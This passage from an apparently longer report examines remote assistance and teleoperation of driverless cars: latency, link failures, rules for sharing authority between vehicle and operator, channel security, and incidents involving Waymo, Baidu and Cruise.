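|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | about 1.5 |
| 10 mph | 2.2 | 4.5 | 3.3 | about 10 |
| 30 mph | 6.7 | 13.4 | 30.0 | about 50 |

At 10 mph, the car covers two-thirds of its stopping distance before the brakes act, so a faster response would help more than stronger brakes. At 30 mph, braking accounts for most of the distance, but delay in the link still adds more than the length of a car. Variation in the delay makes the problem worse. Cauchi and colleagues cite several studies showing that drivers can adapt to a short, steady delay more easily than to one that keeps changing.

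The report from Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. According to the report, no research or federal standard has set a comparable threshold for remote assistance. Such a threshold would be hard to set, because an operator who gives advice doesn't need an unbroken stream of data, and the ADS avoids collisions while it waits for her. Brecht and colleagues regard trajectory guidance as less sensitive to latency than direct control, because when the operator sends a complete trajectory, a delay postpones the start of the manoeuvre but does not distort the steering.

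When an operator gives advice, her thinking time usually matters more than transmission time. In the manhole simulation she took 26 seconds to send a new limit, so an extra quarter of a second would have made almost no difference. But the scene can change during those 26 seconds. The software can check an old path against new sensor data, but it may be unable to check an old answer. For example, an operator may correctly report that a school bus's warning signals are off, but the driver may switch them on before her answer arrives. A faster network would hardly reduce this risk. It would help more to label each answer with the time of the picture the operator saw, and have the car request a new one if the answer is too old.

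### When the link fails

A stationary car that loses its connection while waiting for advice can usually stay where it is. Waymo says a moving car can drive on until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Interiano says an Aurora truck that gets no answer would make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway. Markey's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can reach a safe place without the guidance it has requested.

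That objection is strongest when an operator has helped a car beyond its operational design domain. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that cannot drive through roadworks by itself. An operator guides it in, but the link fails halfway through, leaving the car where its ADS was not designed to operate. The car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that another vehicle runs into it.

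They propose permitting teleoperation only where a dedicated onboard system can bring the car to a minimal risk condition without the operator. Stopping safely is easier than finding a way through roadworks, so operators could still help in some places that the ADS cannot handle. The limit on where they could help would depend on what the vehicle can do alone rather than on network coverage. The proposal departs from ISO 23793-1, which treats the safe stop as a function within the ADS rather than as a separate system.

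A remotely driven car without an ADS has fewer options, and many designs make it brake to a standstill as soon as the link fails. In a 2025 study, Brettin and colleagues simulated the effect on a human driver close behind. They took about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of a straight city street and made the front car brake at 3.41 metres per second squared. If the driver behind needed one second to react, 8 to 9 per cent of the scenes ended in a collision. If the driver needed two seconds, 49 to 73 per cent did, depending on how the team modelled the driver.

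These are not real crash rates, because every scene assumes that the link has failed and that someone is following, and many of the scenes are successive moments from the same pair of cars. The study does show that an immediate stop can be dangerous even in city traffic. A following driver can often anticipate braking for a red light or a pedestrian, but cannot see that the vehicle ahead has lost its connection.

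When the front car braked half as hard, the collision rate fell to about 1 per cent with a one-second reaction time and to 19 to 35 per cent with a two-second one. But halving the braking rate also doubles the braking distance, which increases the danger to anyone ahead. Researchers in Munich have proposed a "free corridor" to deal with this. The remote driver's screen shows the path along which the car would brake if the link failed, and she has to keep that path clear. She has to drive slowly if the corridor is long, and shortening it requires harder braking. A pedestrian can also walk into the corridor after the link fails.

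Automatic emergency braking is not enough for a car that has lost its driver, because it reacts only when a collision is imminent. The car needs to stop, and preferably steer, before then.

### Comparing three rules of authority

Even without technical failures, the choice of who decides affects how many unsafe instructions the vehicle carries out. Suppose the vehicle approves 2 per cent of unsafe moves and refuses 10 per cent of safe ones, while the operator approves 5 per cent of unsafe moves and refuses 4 per cent of safe ones. These figures are invented, and the example assumes for now that the vehicle's errors are independent of the operator's.

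This example assumes that the vehicle's software wrongly approves 2 per cent of unsafe moves, the remote operator wrongly approves 5 per cent, and their errors are independent. If the car needs both approvals, it carries out an unsafe move only when both are wrong, which is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1 per cent of the time. If one approval is enough, both must be right to stop an unsafe move, so the car carries out 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9 per cent of them. If the operator's decision replaces the software's, the car carries out 5 per cent. The same method can be used to calculate the share of safe moves that the car needlessly refuses.

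| Rule | Unsafe moves approved | Safe moves refused |
|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 0.1% | 13.6% |
| The operator's answer replaces the vehicle's | 5% | 4% |
| Either approval is enough | 6.9% | 0.4% |

The rule that allows the fewest unsafe moves also causes the most needless stops, and vice versa. Which error does more total harm depends partly on how often unsafe moves are proposed. If 50 of every 1,000 proposed moves are unsafe, requiring both approvals does less total harm than accepting either one when an unsafe move is more than about 37 times as harmful as a needless stop. If only 5 in 1,000 are unsafe, the threshold rises to nearly 400, because requiring both causes more needless stops for each unsafe move it prevents. Requiring both would still be the better choice on an ordinary street, though perhaps not on a railway crossing.

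US robotaxi companies describe a process close to the first rule. When a car cannot proceed without help, the operator has to suggest a move and the vehicle has to accept it. But Waymo's cars often resolve their own requests before the operator answers. The vehicle then decides alone, and on these figures 2 per cent of unsafe moves would go ahead, compared with 0.1 per cent when both must agree.

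### When both sides share the same mistake

The figure of 0.1 per cent depends heavily on the software and the operator making errors independently. But glare can mislead both the software and an operator who sees only the vehicle's camera images. Suppose the operator still approves 5 per cent of unsafe moves overall, but 40 per cent of those the software has approved. Requiring both approvals then lets through 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8 per cent of unsafe moves, eight times as many as before.

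The problem is worse when the remote operator answers the vehicle's question, because her answer changes the picture of the road that the software uses to check its path. If the software treats her "yes" as a fact, its check adds nothing to her judgement, and 5 per cent of unsafe moves get through, as they would without the check. Finding out how often people err in this position, and why, requires experiments and accident reports.

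A second approval is therefore most useful when it rests on different evidence. Lidar, which doesn't depend on sunlight, can help where both the software and the operator have been relying on cameras. A roadside camera on the far side of the van would also help, provided the operator sees its pictures directly. Designers could also have the software save the estimate it made before asking the operator and compare it with her answer. A strong conflict between the two would then lead to another check instead of a manoeuvre.

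### Intruders and the stop command

All these checks are designed for instructions from a well-meaning operator. An intruder who took over the channel could knowingly send harmful instructions to many vehicles at once. *Autonomous Vehicle Security* (2024) describes a 2015 case in which researchers gained remote control of the brakes and steering of a Jeep Cherokee through a connection that accepted commands without authenticating the sender. The Jeep had a human driver and no remote operators, but the case shows why a vehicle should authenticate the sender before carrying out a command, even one in the correct format.

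The companies that answered Markey describe encryption and authentication for their operators. These measures keep out strangers but offer little protection against a dishonest employee or an intruder who takes over an employee's computer after she has logged in. The vehicle's ability to refuse instructions, which Aurora and Waymo count as protection against hackers, provides a second defence. The collision test should reject a path into a wall whether it comes from a hijacker or from an operator's mistake.

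A hijacker could still get past these checks by sending false answers to questions that the car cannot settle for itself. If the system allowed remote driving, fixed limits on speed and steering would at least reduce the damage a hijacker could do. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, recommends a similar combination of authenticated commands and limits on control. It estimates that an injected command could make such a robot begin to fall in under 100 milliseconds, too quickly for a person to intervene. A car is more stable, but its defence would also have to be on board.

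Stop commands are harder to protect because the vehicle is supposed to obey them even when it detects no danger, in case the operator has noticed something the sensors missed. An intruder who can send a stop command therefore doesn't have to get past a collision test. Stopping one car might only block a lane, but stopping a whole fleet at rush hour could delay ambulances across a city. The intruder may not need to send a command at all, since jamming the link makes many vehicles stop or pull over by themselves.

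Requiring the car to check whether each stop command is justified would defeat the command's purpose, but designers can control how the car stops and how many cars one person can stop. To reduce the risk of a rear-end collision, the car could brake gently and pull over unless its sensors detect a reason to brake hard. One operator might be allowed to stop a single car immediately but need a second person's approval to stop a hundred. Waiting for that approval would delay the response to a real emergency, such as a software fault that affected every car, so the company would need someone available to give it within seconds.

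## When the operator is wrong

The vehicle's onboard checks give little protection when a remote operator answers the vehicle's query incorrectly. Federal investigators have published an unusually detailed sequence of events for one such case, which occurred in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026.

### Six vehicles pass a school bus

The fullest account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, hinged stop signs on the driver's side, were extended. The road has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider, so Texas law required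 traffic on both sides to stop. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming the other way in the left of the two eastbound through lanes, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software asked the control centre, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, this time in the lane to the Waymo's right. An operator in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

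The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the board's findings. The board reported that the operator gave a wrong answer and that the car then moved, but it had not named a probable cause as of September 2026, and the press had reported none by early December. The investigation may well run into 2027. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* projected 12 to 14 months from January 2026, while Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

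### Why the operator may have said "No"

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the operator held a US driving licence, whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, and why the car followed the unsafe guidance.

The operator probably had a US licence. Waymo lets its overseas operators work with a local licence instead, but those operators, who make up half the total, are in the Philippines. The other half are in Arizona or Michigan, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). In any case, the software's prompt was about whether the signals were on, and a driver who knows the law perfectly can still misread a picture.

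A slow connection is also an unlikely explanation. The car had stopped for the bus before it sent the question, and the stop arms were still out when it drove off. A picture a few seconds old would therefore have shown much the same scene as a live one.

Poor picture quality is a more plausible explanation. The Waymo was facing east less than half an hour after sunrise, so its forward cameras may have been pointing towards a low sun. The strobing lights could also have looked as if they were off, because a camera can capture a strobe between flashes. Glare could make a stop arm hard to see, but neither effect would hide it completely. The board's account mentions neither glare nor a fault in the video.

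The traffic may have misled the operator as well. Four cars had passed the bus before the operator answered, as cars normally do when a bus's signals are off. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the passing cars prompted the software to ask for help. The board gives only the order of events, so this link is uncertain. If Shepardson is right, the same lawbreaking drivers may have made the software doubt its first reading and then reinforced the operator's wrong one.

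The question could be misunderstood because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and a "No" could apply to either. An operator looking at a different vehicle could also have truthfully answered "No". Waymo could reduce this risk by marking the bus on the screen, asking about the lights and the stop arms separately, and offering "cannot tell" as an answer. The board quotes only the prompt and the reply and does not describe the screen, so Waymo may already do some of this.

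### How much one answer should count

The car could reject the operator's answer, but if its software had low confidence, it had little basis for doing so. How reliable must an operator be for her "No" alone to justify driving on?

In the earlier example, the software was 60 per cent certain that the signals were active. Suppose again that moving when the car should have stayed does a thousand times as much harm as a needless wait. The car should then go only if the remaining probability of active signals is below about 1 in 1,000. Let *x* be the probability that the operator's answer is wrong. After a "No", the odds that the signals are active are

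0.6*x* : 0.4(1 − *x*),

and these fall to 1 in 1,000 only when *x* is about 1 in 1,500.

That is a demanding standard. *The work organization in teleoperated driving* (Grabbe, Brettschneider and Bengler, 2024) puts the probability of an error at between 1 in 100 and 3 in 10 when an operator intervenes in a manoeuvre or chooses between trajectories. Lacking suitable values for remote operators, the paper took this range from much older human reliability figures that Swain and Guttmann compiled for nuclear power plants. The range is therefore a rough guide, and answering a question about a bus may be easier than choosing a trajectory. But even an operator who erred only 1 time in 100 would be wrong 15 times too often for a car to rely on her "No" alone.

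The result depends heavily on the assumed harm. If passing the bus wrongly were only 50 times as harmful as waiting, an error rate of 1 in 100 would be low enough. With children boarding, the higher ratio seems more reasonable, particularly since the bus will leave within a minute or two and the car can then go without anyone's answer.

A designer could therefore treat the two answers differently. The car would stay where it is after a single "Yes", but after a "No" it would move only if there was further evidence, such as the bus pulling away or a second operator reaching the same answer from a clearer camera angle. This would cause a few unnecessary delays beside buses whose signals were off.

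Markey's office treats the case as a reason to doubt that vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The strength of that reason depends on the probability the software assigned to the signals being active before it sent the question, which the board has not published. If that probability was close to 100%, the software's ability to refuse the operator's answer failed badly. If it was about 50%, the main fault was a design that let one answer decide.

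### What Waymo changed, and what it had already changed

Waymo has said little in public about the operator's answer. A spokesperson told the Austin broadcaster KXAN that the company appreciated the board's work and would cooperate, School Bus Fleet reported. The company was also working with the school district on tests with buses to better understand the lighting patterns of stop arms. The tests suggest that Waymo thought the signals were hard to read in some conditions, but they could help improve the software, the operators' training or both.

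If Waymo followed its usual practice of withdrawing an operator's certificate after a mistake, the operator in Novi had to retrain before answering such questions again. Retraining would address that operator's performance but would not change how the question is worded or how much weight the answer carries. Waymo did not mention changing either in its statements to KXAN and Reuters.

The January case is separate from a larger group of school bus violations that are not known to involve a remote operator. Tanya Topka, an official at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, emailed Waymo about those violations on 24 November 2025. Her email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), refers to 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. The district wanted Waymo to stop operating while pupils were travelling to and from school,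 and Waymo refused.

Waymo explained the cause of some of these violations in a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph, then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

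In those cases, the software itself decided to go. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025 and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. The fix stopped the cars from putting avoiding an obstruction ahead of waiting for the bus, but it could not prevent an operator from giving a wrong answer two months later.

The filing links 12 traffic citations to the software fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The school district had counted 19 incidents by late November, so some may have had another cause. An operator may have been involved even though none is mentioned. The same is true of two later incidents that the board is investigating, on 14 January and 25 March 2026. Neither the board's account of the first nor Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026), which reports the second, mentions a remote operator.

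NHTSA has since begun examining whether the correction worked. On 9 November 2026 it opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo updated the fleet. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March.

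The regulator also intends to find out what caused the later incidents, and it would help to know whether the software had asked an operator in each case. A repaired car that now waits where it used to drive on may ask for help more often, and more of the remaining mistakes could then come from operators. Another software update would not be enough to correct those. Koopman's view that regulators should judge a robotaxi and its remote assistants as one system helps here, because reviewing the software alone would not reveal a problem when a car correctly followed an operator's wrong answer.

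### Mistakes at the steering wheel

A remote driver's mistakes can directly affect how the vehicle moves. She may misjudge a gap, or pull away before noticing a kerb or barrier that the camera doesn't show clearly.

At Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving, a car has one-ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph, but it can still seriously injure a pedestrian. A slow car can also cause harm by being in the wrong place, such as when it creeps into a junction and forces a faster vehicle to swerve. Similarly, the moped rider in the earlier Waymo case fell, although no collision was reported.

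Tesla withheld the details of its crashes from Markey, so the natural place to look for mistakes of this kind is the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA. The speed and damage alone would not show who made the mistake. An investigator would also need to know who was controlling the car in the last few seconds, what the remote driver could see, which command she sent last and whether the ADS tried to stop the car. If a car hits a barrier at 8 mph under remote control, the driver may have steered badly, or she may have braked in time for the obstacle on her screen when the video was delayed and the car was already closer to the barrier than it appeared.

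The reason she was driving would also matter. If the software had kept the vehicle stationary because it had correctly detected the barrier, she would have overruled a correct decision. But both she and the software would have contributed to the mistake if the software had failed and handed her control a metre from the barrier.

### The urge to step in

Some mistakes begin earlier, when an operator decides that a waiting car needs help although it would soon have moved by itself. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) studied this decision with 24 participants at Coventry University. Each participant acted as a remote operator and watched a 50-inch screen showing one video per car. They completed four 15-minute trials, with three, five, seven and nine cars. Their only task was to spot cars that were stuck and pass them to a second, imaginary operator.

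The display showed them the view from the front of the car, a timer for how long it had been stationary, and a short message with the reason for the stop, such as traffic lights or congestion. A coloured border around the video was green when the car was moving, amber when it had stopped but was expected to continue, and red when it might be stuck. The amber alert normally came on after 10 seconds at a standstill.

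In each trial, Bogg and Birrell left out the amber alert once, during the last stop made by one of the cars. Participants intervened more often without the alert, although Bogg and Birrell had expected them to overlook more cars that needed help. This happened both at stops designed to require help and at long stops that needed none, such as when a passenger was getting out. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.004 and p = 0.002).

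Bogg and Birrell attribute this to the Zeigarnik effect, the tension people feel when something remains unfinished, and to action bias, a preference for doing something over waiting. They suggest that the amber border reassured participants because it showed that the car had registered the stop. But the alert also reduced interventions in the cases that were meant to prompt them.

Some participants may reasonably have concluded that the car's software had failed and called for help, which would be a simpler explanation for part of the result. When the alert failed to appear, the border apparently stayed green, which participants had learned to read as "moving", while the video and the timer showed a stationary car. To separate this response to a suspected fault from a general urge to act, an experiment would need a third display with no coloured border. The missing alert also always came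 at the end of a car's video, so tiredness or practice may have played a part.

Long stops were the main trigger for unnecessary interventions. Stops where participants intervened unnecessarily lasted 30.4 seconds on average, compared with 18.9 seconds for all stops that needed no help. The length of a stop was strongly correlated (0.83) with the share of participants who intervened. If that figure includes the stops designed to need help, which were deliberately longer, the true effect of waiting time is smaller than it suggests. The table shows where the unnecessary interventions occurred.

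| Reason for the stop | Share of unnecessary interventions | Average length of such stops |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger getting in or out | 53.7% | 45.2 seconds |
| Traffic lights | 22.4% | 21.0 seconds |
| Congestion | 17.4% | 21.7 seconds |
| Pedestrians on the road | 6.4% | 12.3 seconds |

The order partly reflects how often each kind of stop occurred in the videos. But participants also said they doubted passenger stops because they could not see whether the passenger was making progress. One said that as time passed without news, a deliberate stop came to look like a malfunction. Some asked for a camera inside the car or for further messages. A line of text such as "passenger loading luggage" might prevent more of these interventions than a better view of the road.

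An unnecessary intervention in the experiment wasted only a colleague's time, but in service an impatient operator with final authority could move a car that is waiting for a pedestrian she has not noticed.

### When operators go along with the car

The car's written message influenced participants more than anything else on the screen. They intervened 92 per cent of the time when the message was a request for help, and left the car alone 94 per cent of the time when it was not. Most said they valued the messages and used them to decide whether to intervene.

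Designers want high agreement when the messages are right. But the two percentages don't show how participants would respond to a wrong message, because those who agreed with a correct one may have deferred to it or checked the video themselves. To measure deference, an experimenter would have to display false messages, such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights" when the car is stopped at a junction without any, and count how many participants notice.

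Deference to the software matters most where the operator's approval is meant to be a second check, as at Motional and May Mobility. If an operator approves nearly everything because the software is usually right, her approval adds little on the rare occasion when the software is wrong. A company could test for this during ordinary shifts by mixing in replayed scenes with a flawed plan, just as airport security services insert images of weapons into X-ray scans.

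The Austin question avoided one form of this problem because it asked about the signals without proposing an answer. But the car had stopped, which was a sign that the software had at first classified the signals as active. The operator either gave that sign little weight or didn't think of it. Displaying the software's own estimate might have helped, though it would also encourage operators to repeat it. The Coventry experiment was not designed to show which of the two errors is more common.

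### Workload and time pressure

In the Coventry study, situations meant to call for help came up about once every 10 minutes per car, so participants watching nine cars faced one nearly every minute, in addition to all the harmless stops. Waymo's operators don't have to watch their cars, so they are less tempted to step in too early. But in Austin this also meant that the car had already stopped for the bus before anyone in Michigan saw the scene.

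Estimates of how many cars one person can support vary widely. Grabbe and colleagues cite a calculation by Goodall in which fewer than 400 operators could replace 3.9 million Uber drivers, or nearly 10,000 drivers per operator. Goodall assumed that a car needs help only once every 17,847 kilometres and that each request takes one to ten minutes. The companies Ottopia and Einride planned for ten vehicles per operator. Waymo's ratio of about 43 is much closer to that than to Goodall's, perhaps because its cars also send questions when they could proceed without an answer.

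The average ratio of cars to operators doesn't account for moments when many cars need help at once. Suppose a storm causes 300 of 3,000 cars to send a question in the same minute, and each answer takes 30 seconds. With 70 operators each answering one question at a time, the last cars would wait about two and a half minutes. The operators would also feel pressure to hurry, and Grabbe and colleagues point out that time pressure in particular changes the probability of human error. Wrong answers are therefore probably more likely in a storm, when the cars' sensors are also less able to detect the error.

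Grabbe and colleagues use a reliability formula to show how the operator's mistakes add to the car's failures. Let *V* be the average time between failures of the vehicle, *O* the average time between failures of the operator and *R* the time needed to resolve a vehicle failure. If the journey continues without interruption only while both are working, the average time between failures of the combination is

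1 / (1/*V* + 1/*O* + *R*/(*V* × *O*)).

In one example, the car needs help every 20 minutes, each problem takes 5 minutes to resolve, and the operator gets 30 per cent of them wrong, or roughly one an hour. The car and operator together then run for only about 14 minutes between failures. If the operator got just 1 per cent wrong, that would rise to nearly 20 minutes. It could not exceed 20 minutes, because the car would still stop that often.

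These numbers are illustrative, and a robotaxi that needed help so often would be of little use. The formula also counts a harmless stop and a dangerous mistake as one failure each, so it measures interruptions better than risk. It still supports Grabbe and colleagues' conclusion that the car must be extremely reliable. Better training can reduce the share of wrong answers operators give, but a car that requests help less often also gives them fewer chances to be wrong. A developer could abuse this by making the software request help less often, and the car would then make some of the same mistakes without consulting anyone.

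## When the vehicle is wrong or will not move

A remote operator can correct a vehicle's mistake only if she learns of it in time, has a working connection and can get the vehicle to respond. In several incidents since 2023, at least one of these conditions was not met. Most of the vehicles stood still and blocked ambulances, buses or other traffic, but one moved when it should have stayed still.

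### An ambulance in Austin

Early on 1 March 2026, a Waymo car was picking up a passenger near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. It began a U-turn, stopped sideways in the road and blocked an ambulance. Axios describes a bystander's nearly two-minute video of the car.

A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the standoff. He scanned a QR code on the side of the car with his phone, which put him in contact with Waymo's specialists, and after about another 30 seconds he could climb into the front seat. He needed nearly another minute to disengage the ADS and drive the car into a nearby parking garage. Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance looked for another route, and police said the incident had no serious consequences.

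Axios does not mention a request from the car or a suggestion from a remote operator, so it is unclear whether the car rejected help, was waiting for it or never requested it. If the car rejected a good path, the operator needed the power to overrule it. If it was waiting, she needed to answer faster. If it never requested help, she needed permission to step in without a request, which Waymo's operators do not have.

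Koopman told Axios that people are remarkably good at muddling through new and uncertain situations, where machine learning is at its worst. But the officer also had advantages over a remote operator. He could look in every direction, hear the ambulance and tell bystanders to get out of the way.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Although Waymo's cars can treat such signals as four-way stops, some first asked an operator to confirm that they should cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that these requests created a backlog and that slow replies added to the congestion. The company also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

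In a timeline for the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that signals began to fail at about noon but that its cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests from the cars began to rise well above their usual level, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and told cars to park or return to their depots.

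Between noon and 11 p.m. the fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car. Waymo first withheld the number as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), but disclosed it three weeks later. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 robotaxis, although only 829 were in the area.

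Even if every stop had lasted only two minutes, the cars would have stood still for 53 hours in total. The total could be much greater, because Waymo did not publish how long the longer stops lasted. The company points out that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge.

The waiting cars would not cross until an operator answered "yes", so an unanswered request had the same effect as a "no". For this type of request, Waymo had in practice given its operators a veto, although it describes them as advisers.

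A small shortage of operators can produce a long queue. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 operators are free to answer these questions and each takes 30 seconds, so they answer 40 a minute. If 44 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by four cars a minute. After 55 minutes, the time between the surge and the suspension of service, 220 cars are waiting and a new request takes five and a half minutes to reach an operator. With a tenth fewer requests or a tenth more operators, no queue would form. Waiting cars send no further requests, which would slow the queue's growth, but they can also block other cars, which may then need help themselves.

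Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, noticed this in pictures of the outage in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, where some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, someone has to work out which car must move first, which is difficult if each operator deals with one car at a time. Smith also speculated that operators may have been in contact with the cars but unable to recommend anything the cars would accept. The backlog explains most of the delay without this, but it could still have happened to individual cars. Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department told a city hearing that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled vehicle, KQED reports. He did not explain why.

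According to Fortune (2025), Koopman considered the stoppage an "operational management failure" and saw no sign that the cars' software had failed. Waymo's timeline supports his view. The cars could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out, but the company let them send more requests than its operators could answer.

### What the city recorded

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that evening and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

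The city dispatched an ambulance at 5:14 p.m., and a disabled Waymo blocked it. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. Another Waymo held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes, and a third blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire.

The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Incidents peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Empty cars remain on the road after rides are cancelled because they still have to get past dark traffic signals to reach their depots.

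SFMTA warns that its figures are probably too low, because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. It also warns that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. Waymo knows of two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car, while the city's records contain at least four.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo told the commission that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information about why a signal is dark and reduces the number of requests they send. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told the hearing that the company had improved its staffing for major incidents, but he could not say how many people it had added.

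Marking a blackout gives some decisions back to the vehicle. If a car no longer needs an operator to confirm that a signal is dark, a shortage of operators cannot hold it at the junction. But then no operator is there to notice if the car has misjudged the crossing traffic.

The change also helps only with dark traffic signals. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos stalled in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks, and several ran out of charge, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). An operator cannot move a car with an empty battery, whatever her authority, and a tow truck must get through the same traffic to reach it.

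### A hundred stationary cars in Wuhan

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports that Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that the cars stopped without pulling over, some in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries, although videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting some of the cars.

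It is not clear whether remote staff could have moved them. Police suspected a system failure, which could mean many things. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) interviewed a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car played an automated message about a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that because so many cars stopped at once, a communication failure between the cars and Baidu's central systems was more likely than a fault in the driving software. He said such a failure can prevent remote monitoring and intervention. Baidu had given no explanation when the article appeared.

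Lu's experience suggests that the failure did not cut off every car for the whole evening. At first he could not get through, and the system repeatedly disconnected his calls, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. He told Wang that his car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded. Either someone could by then send the car a command, or the connection had returned and the software moved the car by itself. In another car, a screen displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came, The Republic reports.

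Baidu has employed remote drivers in Wuhan, so its staff may have had more control over a car than Waymo's operators do, but that control would have been useless without a connection. According to Waymo, the connection in San Francisco worked, but there were too few operators to answer. That connection may also have come close to failing, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disabled mobile phone networks.

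When the connection fails, the outcome depends entirely on what the vehicle does by itself. Zhu said the cars should ideally have been able to pull over. Gioino (2026) reports that the Chinese government suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles a few weeks after the outage.

### Two cars after a collision

A driverless car can also be wrong to pull over without human help. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then drove about 20 feet towards the kerb at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her underneath, but she survived.

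Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the woman had fallen out of view of the car's lidar. The software also mistook the frontal impact for a side collision, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car therefore pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop and stayed in place.

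Cruise's operators had no realistic chance to prevent this. According to Fortune (2024), staff in the Arizona control room learned of the crash within seconds, but the car had already begun to pull over by the time a three-second video appeared on the operators' screens. At 7.7 mph a car covers 20 feet in less than two seconds, so the movement probably took only a few seconds. Even with a stop button, an operator would have had to recognise the danger and react in that time, using a video that did not show the woman under the car.

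The next video also left out the dragging. It lasted 14 seconds and ended just after the collision, so anyone who relied on it could have concluded that the car had hit a pedestrian and simply stopped. The Autopian summarises a timeline compiled by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors commissioned to investigate Cruise's dealings with regulators. The timeline puts the first impact at 9:29 p.m. and the video's transmission at 9:32.

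By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state commission. Cruise's representatives did not mention the dragging in their first meetings with regulators. They played or tried to play the full video and expected officials to see from it what had happened, but poor internet connections probably kept some of them from seeing it properly. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later.

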